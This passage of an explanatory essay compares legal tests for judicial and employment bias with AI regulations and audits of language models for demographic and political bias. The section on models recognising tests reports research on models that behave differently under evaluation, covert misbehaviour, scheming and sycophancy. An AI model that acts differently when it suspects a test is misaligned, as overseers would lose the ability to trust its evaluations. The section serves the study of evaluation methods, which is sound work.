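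A defender of the test can reply that the observer is supposed to be informed, not average. The Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland said in *Re Purcell's application* (2008) that apparent bias depends on a considered judgment of the relevant facts and not on an impression from an incomplete picture. A poll of people who have read one sentence is therefore weak evidence against the courts. Higgins and Levy concede much of this and do not recommend reforms based on their surveys. They point out that a representative sample presumably includes some fair-minded and well-informed people, unless the observer is purely aspirational, but nobody can tell which respondents they were.

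The survey gives a good reason not to follow average opinion, because a court that did so would have to start removing judges for their faith. Most respondents saw no problem with a judge of the same age, race or sex as a person complaining of discrimination. But 46% of Australians would disqualify a Muslim judge from hearing a Muslim's claim of religious discrimination, and only 39% would allow it. In the UK the figures were 41% and 42%. Higgins and Levy can't say whether this reflects hostility to Muslims or a belief that religion is different from other characteristics, and they regret not having asked the same question about a Christian judge. In both countries, 55% would disqualify a Catholic judge from hearing a challenge to abortion laws. English courts, however, have said that they cannot conceive of a valid objection based on a judge's religion.

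Another defence is that judges reason better when they have to imagine an outsider. Baroness Hale argued in *Gillies* (2006) that insiders can miss faults that outsiders easily see. *Lawal*, in which the House of Lords ended a familiar practice among part-time judges, fits her description, as does *Charisteas v Charisteas*, a long-running Australian family dispute. While the case was before him, the judge met the wife's barrister for a drink or coffee about four times and exchanged numerous text messages with her. The barrister said they had not discussed the substance of the case. The High Court unanimously ordered a retrial in 2021, but a majority of the appeal court below had applied the same test to the same facts and dismissed the husband's complaint, so imagining an outsider does not reliably help judges see what insiders miss.

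### Who should decide the objection?

The first appeal decision in *Charisteas* prompted the government to ask the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) whether the law on bias was still good enough to maintain public confidence. The ALRC reviewed 745 judgments and surveyed judges, lawyers and court users. It concluded in December 2021 that the test for bias did not need amending, and most of its 14 recommendations concerned the procedures and institutions around the test.

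Its surveys found that judges and lawyers disagreed sharply about those procedures. More than four-fifths of the judges thought the existing procedures encouraged litigants to allege bias when appropriate, but only about a quarter of the lawyers agreed. Almost three-quarters of the lawyers thought the procedures led people to raise bias too seldom, compared with only one in twenty judges. The lawyers had volunteered to take part, so dissatisfied lawyers may be over-represented. Still, a lawyer would understandably hesitate to ask a judge, in open court, to rule that the judge himself appears biased.

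The ALRC therefore recommended that a judge sitting alone should be able to pass an objection to a colleague, and that where several judges sit together, all of them should decide it. This would bring the courts closer to public opinion. Higgins and Levy asked people in the UK and Australia who should play a part in such decisions, allowing more than one answer. In both countries 48% chose a different, independent judge, while 26% in the UK and 33% in Australia chose the judge under suspicion. The ALRC also wanted published guidelines, quicker appeals and a federal judicial commission to hear complaints about judges. Two smaller recommendations were that courts should regularly measure how fair their users think the proceedings are, and that they should develop a policy on statistical analysis of judges' decisions, the kind of evidence that failed in *ALA15*.

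In September 2022 the government accepted in principle the three recommendations addressed to it: the commission, a more transparent process for appointing judges, and annual statistics on the diversity of the judiciary (ALRC, 2022). A discussion paper on the commission followed in January 2023 (Doraisamy, 2023, *Federal judicial commission could consider complaints about current, former judges*).

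### Confidence in AI judges

People may also distrust an AI judge for being a machine, before anyone has alleged bias. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured this distrust in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In September 2020 they asked 1,710 Americans to read a short story about a man called John Smith, who wanted either a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on its lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, and John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing with the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

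The researchers also varied whether the decision was "interpretable". In the interpretable version, the decision-maker used a flowchart, so John or anyone else could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have happened if one had been different. In the other version, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

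On average, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 and an interpretable decision by 0.31. The kind of case mattered more than any of these. When a human decided, bail scored about a point higher than the camera arbitration, and sentencing scored higher still. The algorithm's disadvantage was about the same in all three cases, which is surprising if one expects people to insist on a human when years in prison are at stake.

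In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human judge this time, while a hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30. An algorithm that gave John both therefore scored about the same as a human who gave him neither. However, both features helped human judges about as much as they helped algorithms, so people still preferred the human when the two offered the same procedure.

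People's reasons for preferring the human seem to have been fairly practical. The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. The belief that a human would better understand John's perspective explained 12%, and the sense that he had been able to voice his arguments only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the experiment could not check, because only the judge, and not people's beliefs, could be randomly assigned. If the estimates are roughly right, better evidence of accuracy might close much of the gap.

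The experiments predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since. A more basic limitation is that nothing in the stories suggested bias. The algorithm had no developer with a stake in John's case, and nobody had found that it treated groups differently. So the results show how much people trust a procedure, not whether a fair-minded observer would suspect a particular decision-maker of bias.

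These studies also don't show how people would react to internal evidence. Anyone can follow a flowchart, but the public would mostly have to take an expert's report on a model's activations on trust. The closest comparison may be the asylum question, where most of the people who had objected still did so after learning that there was no evidence that the judge held the offending views. A report that found no bias in the hiring model might reassure applicants more, because it would offer positive evidence about the model, or less, because the evidence would come from the company that built it. A report that revealed a latent bias might well reduce confidence in a system whose decisions had looked fair to everyone.

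## When does the law look at motive or effect instead, and what do AI rules require?

The fair-minded observer test applies to judges and others who must be impartial between parties. In the United States, by contrast, a rejected job applicant can't win a discrimination case just by showing that the company looks biased. She has to show either why it rejected her or how its hiring methods affect people like her. The first kind of claim is called disparate treatment and usually depends on the employer's motive. The second is called disparate impact and can succeed even if the employer meant no harm.

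### Proving a motive

To prove disparate treatment, the applicant must show that the employer treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. Employers rarely admit this, so courts accept indirect evidence. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), she can begin by showing that she was qualified, that the employer turned her down, and that it kept looking for someone with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and she wins if she persuades the court that the real reason was discrimination. Her lawyers can question the hiring manager under oath about what he was thinking, though English law forbids questioning a judge in this way.

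An explicit rule can be disparate treatment whatever its motive. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they could prove they were infertile. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, even if the company meant well. A screening program that took five points off every woman's score would presumably be sex discrimination for the same reason, even if its designer had nothing against women.

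A discrimination claim under the US Constitution, which binds government bodies rather than private employers, requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In the leading case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a written test that they failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. They did not allege that the department had set out to exclude them, and they lost. Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, quote the central passage, in which the Court refused to hold an official act unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact".

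The Court did add that a lopsided effect can be evidence of purpose. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, went further and thought that what actually happened is often better evidence of intent than descriptions of the decision-maker's state of mind. So even where motive matters most in American law, courts tend to infer it from outward evidence.

### Measuring an effect

Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, had kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. When Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, took effect in 1965, the company began requiring applicants for its better jobs to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. Black applicants met these requirements at a far lower rate than white applicants. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme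 Court did not overturn that finding. It still ruled against the company, because nobody had shown that the requirements were related to the work.

Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A claimant must identify a particular employment practice that causes a disparity. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

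The usual way to measure a disparity is to compare selection rates. Suppose a screening model passes 40 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted by four federal agencies in 1978. Under the guidelines, a ratio below that threshold generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

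It falls short by only two people, though, since 32 Black applicants would have brought the ratio to 0.8. With 100 applicants in each group, an even-handed process would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more by chance about 14% of the time. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a million. The guidelines account for this by having agencies also consider sample size and statistical significance. The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, and a court can rule for or against an employer whether its ratio is above or below that figure.

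The hiring model with the uneven competence estimate would be hard to challenge on either effect or motive. Its pass rates are about equal, so there is no disparity to explain. A court considering motive would ask what the employer intended, and this employer neither asked for the difference nor knew about it. An employer who read the engineer's report and kept using the model would face more legal risk, but an applicant would still have to show that the difference had harmed her.

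### Washington turns against disparate impact

The federal government no longer accepts the effects test as its own agencies developed it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The department argues that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so felt pressure to hire by race.

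Under the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks would normally qualify. Claimants would have to prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and also offer an equally effective alternative that causes less of it. Title VII treats offering such an alternative as a second way to win, but the opinion would require it in every case.

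The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) followed by removing references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC also planned to rescind its own part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027.

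The statute remains in force. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still sue private employers for disparate impact and that state laws still apply. A later administration could also withdraw the opinion. The Supreme Court has upheld the doctrine more than once, and in 2015 it also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The constitutional doubts come largely from an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that no other justice joined, though the present Court might be more receptive to them.

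People disagree partly about what an effects test is for. If unequal effects are wrong in themselves, the employer's intentions don't matter. But according to Kim and Eisler, the prevailing view is more modest and holds that disparate impact is useful because it exposes intentional discrimination that nobody could otherwise prove. On that view, courts look at effects for much the same reason that English courts consult an observer, because they can't directly know what the decision-maker was thinking.

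### Are algorithms easier to question than people?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects an applicant can give several acceptable reasons and may not know which one led to the decision. The builders of an algorithm, by contrast, must specify what it should predict, which facts about each applicant it may use, and which past cases it should learn from. If the law makes them keep records of these choices, a court can examine each one.

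Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that learns from the program it produces, which screens applicants. Both can be rerun. Suppose a firm trains a screening program to predict the ratings that its managers gave past employees, and the managers underrated women. The program may predict the ratings very well and still be unfair. An expert could retrain it to predict sales figures instead and count how many more women get through, a test that no one can run on the managers themselves.

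This proposal uses documents that record the choices about aims, inputs and training data, along with the outputs of the reruns, so it does not depend on reading activations. Kleinberg and colleagues accepted that the screening program's workings might be impossible to follow, but thought the program could still be examined.

Litigation supports some of their optimism. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions in their own ways, and the women could not point to one common practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a federal court in California described a software company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join a single age-discrimination action. Kim and Eisler use the two cases to argue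 that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suited people, though courts developed it to police opaque human decisions by their results.

Lenders may not charge people more for being Black, and regulators have traditionally enforced such rules by checking which facts a lender considers. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that this check stops working once a machine-learning program sets the price. She used real mortgage applications from the Boston area, with simulated defaults, to train a hypothetical lender's program on 2,000 borrowers. The program received more than 40 facts about each borrower, but not their race. When she applied it to another 2,000 borrowers, it still rated minority applicants as riskier on the whole than white ones.

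That gap does not by itself show that the program had inferred anyone's race, because the groups also differed in income, debts and other things relevant to default. But an inspector could not tell from the list of inputs whether it had, because a program can infer race from enough correlated facts. Leaving race out of the inputs can also make disparities larger. Gillis concludes that regulators should run a lender's pricing program on a set of borrowers and examine the resulting prices.

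Her objection weakens the part of the argument that relies on inspecting inputs but leaves the part about reruns mostly intact. She agrees that automated pricing gives regulators an opportunity, since the whole pricing rule exists before any customer walks in. Inputs are even harder to inspect with a language model. Its developer trained it to continue text of every kind, long before anybody thought of using it to hire a warehouse supervisor, so a court has no short list of inputs and no hiring-related aim to examine. An employer's instructions to the model partly substitute for these.

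Another problem is who gets to rerun the system. Kim and Eisler think the law is sound and that claimants are losing because they lack data: "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see".

### What AI rules accept as evidence

AI rules deal with this partly by making companies produce evidence before anyone sues. The table compares the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, New York City's law on hiring tools, and the Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memorandum on federal purchases of language models. The AI Act appears twice because it treats hiring systems and general-purpose models separately.

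| Rule | Circumstances | Outputs | Documents | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: hiring systems | Not a test of bias | Performance tests, including for discriminatory effects | Records of data, design and testing | Not routinely |
| AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Not a test of bias | Evaluations and adversarial tests | Technical documentation and incident reports | Not routinely, but the Commission can seek deeper access |
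| New York City | The auditor's independence | Selection or scoring rates by group | Published audit summary | No |
| US federal memorandum | Foreign training or foreign regulation, if the agency asks | User complaints, and vendors' bias tests if the agency asks | Usage policy, model card and user guides | Agencies should avoid demanding weights |

The AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. The supplier must examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, since comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. It must also keep technical documentation that covers testing and possible discriminatory effects. For hiring systems, the supplier normally checks its own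 compliance. A national authority can demand the source code if documents and tests have proved insufficient, but a language model's source code reveals little about what the model learned, because that is stored in the weights. The EU originally set these duties to start in August 2026 but has since moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for hiring systems.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, began in August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, including any methods they used to detect bias in the data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, try to provoke bad behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.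 Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, class the evidence that Article 55 accepts as behavioural tests plus documentation. However, when the European Commission evaluates a model itself, the Act lets it request access through "appropriate technical means". That wording looks broad enough to cover activations and weights, though it mentions neither.

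New York City's law is much narrower. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who rely heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most successful group. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation, but the city's law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish that figure and may keep using the tool, although a claimant's lawyer might use the figure. The audit does not cover age or disability.

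The city applies something close to an appearance standard to the auditor. Anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, cannot audit it, and nobody has to show that the interest would affect the audit's results. The law judges the tool itself by its outputs and does not consider vendors' own conflicts of interest.

The federal memorandum addresses political slant, not unequal treatment of applicants. It implements the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and requires language models to be neutral, truthful and clear about uncertainty. The neutrality principle covers motive as well as outputs, since it forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A slant picked up unintentionally from the training data would not break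 that part of the rule, but the model might still fail the general neutrality requirement.

Vendors must give agencies a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training (often called a model card), user guides and a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests using matched questions about opposing political positions. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. An official might reasonably want to know about these circumstances, much as a litigant would want to know where a judge used to work, though training in another country does not make a model biased.

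Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as weights. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. It exempts national security systems. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for weak scrutiny and for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor that writes its own matched questions can keep the ones its model handles well.

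## What can tests of a system's outputs show?

AI rules rely heavily on output tests. The most useful one for the hiring model is the paired test, in which an auditor separately submits two copies of a résumé that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the applicant's qualifications can't be the reason.

### How a paired test works

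Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 résumés, putting a name common in group A on one version of each and a name common in group B on the other. The table gives invented results.

| | Version B passes | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version A passes | 358 | 42 |
| Version A fails | 18 | 582 |

In 940 pairs both versions got the same answer, so those pairs show no preference for either group. In the other 60, the answer favoured group A 42 times and group B 18 times. Overall, group A's version passed 400 times and group B's 376 times, a gap of 2.4 percentage points.

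If the model had no preference, the 60 pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, the standard way to check this, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (42 − 18)² ÷ (42 + 18) = 9.6. A model with no preference would produce a result that large only about twice in a thousand tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.9 points.

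Pairing makes the test this sensitive. If the auditor had compared 1,000 applicants from group A with 1,000 different applicants from group B, a gap of 2.4 points would have turned up by chance more than a quarter of the time. The four-fifths rule would not have flagged it either, since 37.6% ÷ 40% is 0.94. But among 50,000 applicants from group B, a gap that size would mean about 1,200 fewer interviews.

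If the 60 pairs had split 30–30, McNemar's statistic would be zero, even though 60 applicants would still have got a different answer under a different name. Some of those differences might be noise, because many models generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same résumé. A careful auditor therefore also submits identical copies of a résumé to see how often the answer changes anyway.

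Now suppose that none of the 1,000 pairs differ. The true rate of differences might still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 pairs would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, or up to 300 changed decisions in 100,000 applications. Dividing three by the number of pairs gives approximately the same limit. The limit holds only for prompts like those in the test and does not cover a different job, longer instructions or a signal other than the name. Karvonen and Marks, for instance, found that bias appeared once they made their hiring prompts more realistic.

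### Names are not the only signal

Many employers remove names before screening, so an auditor also has to ask what else on a résumé reveals an applicant's group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 100 real job descriptions from Singapore. They had a language model write one plausible, slightly imperfect, nameless résumé for each job. Then they made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each added section suggested an ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and a gender (male or female), which gave eight groups. One variant might mention Mandarin and building custom computers, and another Malay and baking pastries. With the originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

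Eighteen language models judged the résumés in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between a variant and the original, once in each order, so a model that ignored the additions would pick the variant half the time. In the scoring test, it rated each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group included a top scorer for the job. Since only the additions differed, every group should have included one every time.

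The models could identify an applicant's group from these details almost perfectly, relying mainly on languages for ethnicity and on activities and hobbies for gender. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in direct comparisons and 6.3 points in the scoring test. Chinese men most often came first, while Indian applicants did worst in direct comparisons and Malay women did worst in scoring. The 18 models agreed fairly well on the order of the groups.

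The gaps between groups are better evidence of bias than a second measure, the distance from ideal treatment. In the scoring test this distance was high, averaging 0.702 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that a typical group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs. But a group can lose a tie for first place by a single point out of 100, so the measure shows little about how much the models favoured anyone. The direct comparisons have a different problem, because the original résumé lacked the extra section and a model might prefer a fuller résumé whatever the applicant's ethnicity.

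Tan and colleagues accept that membership in a robotics club may be evidence of an applicant's skills, but the ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When they changed only the language on the résumé, for jobs that required no particular language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried. Their résumés used deliberately stereotyped details, so the gaps measure how models react to strong cues, not how much discrimination happens in practice. Still, the company in the hiring example swapped only names, so it could have missed all of these effects.

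The researchers also asked the models to give a short rationale before deciding. In direct comparisons, the average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, and the distance from ideal treatment rose from 0.201 to 0.222. In scoring, the gap rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points and the distance from 0.702 to 0.759. Some models improved while others got worse, and none of the four statistical tests found a significant shift in either direction. So asking for reasons does not reliably make models stick to qualifications, but the evidence that it increases bias is weak.

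### Testing for political neutrality

Political slant is harder to test in pairs because testers can't hold the case fixed. An essay for gun control must differ from an essay against it, so someone has to judge whether the model put the same effort into both. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a method for judging this in late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests in each pair come from opposing sides and ask for things like a persuasive essay, an analysis of the evidence or a funny story. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on whether the two in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused to help.

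Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used one of its own models to grade it, which could have favoured Claude, though the grader scored two competitors slightly higher. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

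OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer separately, rather than comparing answers in pairs, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. It penalised answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, offered the model's own opinions, covered only one side or refused without good reason. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones.

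OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could show bias.

Anthropic has kept using its test. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without the company's standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. By mid-October the company was reporting 99% for its 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That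 site, which is machine-run, tried its own 36 pairs of prompts on two of the models, and an outside grader judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. When scores are this close to the maximum, the test is of little use for distinguishing between good models.

### Different questions, different verdicts

A developer's test covers a small part of what people will ask, and other people's questions can produce very different results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Researchers told two models to name one candidate to vote for, without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its interface for developers, which it said does not reflect what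 people see in ChatGPT.

Some evidence supports that reply. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), from a group at Princeton, found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that researchers in Sweden had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. They found that GPT's texts were mostly neutral and that no model consistently backed one party, although Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender.

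These findings are compatible, because a model can have a strong lean that appears when a user forbids it to hedge but seldom otherwise. Whether a forced choice is a fair test depends on how the model is used. It seems a poor guide to ordinary conversation, but a hiring model that must answer yes or no faces a forced choice with every résumé.

The Princeton study also shows how a test can miss an effect that occurs in ordinary use. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, but an auditor who opens a new account has none, so the audit can't detect how those memories affect answers. The researchers had 160 users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They compared the two memory-off answers to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, much as a résumé test uses unchanged copies. With memory on, answers moved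 towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. On a seven-point scale of partisan slant, turning memory on changed answers by only about 0.1 points more than that ordinary variation, and the analysis is preliminary.

Tests of demographic bias have the same weakness. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short artificial tests with more realistic tasks on seven models. In one artificial test, the models had to say whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to the physician or the secretary. For the realistic tasks, they wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely unrelated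 to one another, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might not write balanced exercises.

Developers still report results from artificial tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in which one question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Guessing the older person reveals a problem, but a model that answers correctly may still rate older job applicants lower, because the question is unlike the way employers screen people.

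### When a model recognises a test

Even a test that covers the right situations can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) define the differential as a behaviour's rate under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

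Running more tests and averaging the results doesn't solve this. One model might misbehave in every test-like case and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. In an equal mix of the two conditions, both models would misbehave 50% of the time on average. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this example to prove that an average score alone can't show how much a model's behavior differs between the conditions. An auditor has to measure behavior in each condition separately, which requires a convincing imitation of ordinary use.

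There is good evidence that models recognise some tests. Anthropic examined its models' internals and found signs that they suspected a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. Models stated this suspicion less often, in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor who relies on a model to say when it notices a test will therefore probably miss many cases.

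A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and nobody had measured behaviour alongside recognition in the two coding tests. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, comes closer to showing how the two are linked. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw all these cases from published reports and add no measurements of their own.

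None of the cases concerns demographic bias, so whether a hiring model would treat applicants more equally during an audit remains an open question. A paired test is harder to detect in one respect, because the model receives each version separately and can't compare them. Other features could still reveal the test, such as résumés that all follow one template or hobbies that fit a stereotype too neatly. It would be safer to take real applications, change one detail and submit them through the employer's usual system. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the auditor repeats the test under several versions of ordinary conditions, then removes suspected cues one at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. Outsiders can do all of this with queries alone. If they can't build a realistic test, they should limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested.

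Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caveat, acknowledging that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A model with a hidden objective would have the most to gain from recognising a test, but a model's behaviour can differ between settings without such a motive. The UK's AI Security Institute found a 24-percentage-point gap in models' apparent sycophancy, depending only on whether users phrased their prompts as questions.

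### Do auditors need to see the weights?

Even if outputs can mislead, giving auditors the weights as well may not help much when the system is fairly simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a blinded audit of programs that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight such programs on records from a large clinical trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, giving 27% to someone whose predicted risk should have been 50%. In others, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

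The auditor, an OpenAI language model called GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 programs three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only invent patients and see what the program predicted for them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed programs. The three misses all involved the same program, in which the backwards risk factor was weak. A conventional search script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. Their instructions to Astra also named the three kinds, so the result doesn't show how well it would find a problem that nobody had thought of.

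Astra raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 problems it reported that could be checked automatically, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find. Astra also reported problems in 21 of its 24 audits of sound programs, so publishing its lists unchecked would make nearly every program look suspect. When a program did have a planted flaw, Astra almost always listed it first, but that helps only a reader who already knows the flaw exists.

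The blinded audit provides little evidence about whether weights would have helped, because Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of only two programs, both without planted flaws. Astra's simplified formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in those programs' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them. Liu and Yang made a direct comparison on a planted bias in a slightly earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026). They trained a network of 209 weights on simulated records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. When Astra could run calculations, it identified the group in all three audits with the weights and in all three with queries alone. On an unbiased version of the network, it raised one false alarm with the weights and none without them.

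Three audits of each kind are too few to show that the two sorts of access are equally good, and these networks are tiny compared with a language model. The networks are also well suited to auditing by queries. A stroke program takes 25 facts about a patient and gives the same prediction whether a doctor or an auditor is asking. Astra could try a wide range of invented patients and map most of the program's behaviour, but nobody can do that for a hiring model that accepts any text an applicant writes.

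## What can inspection of a model's internals show?

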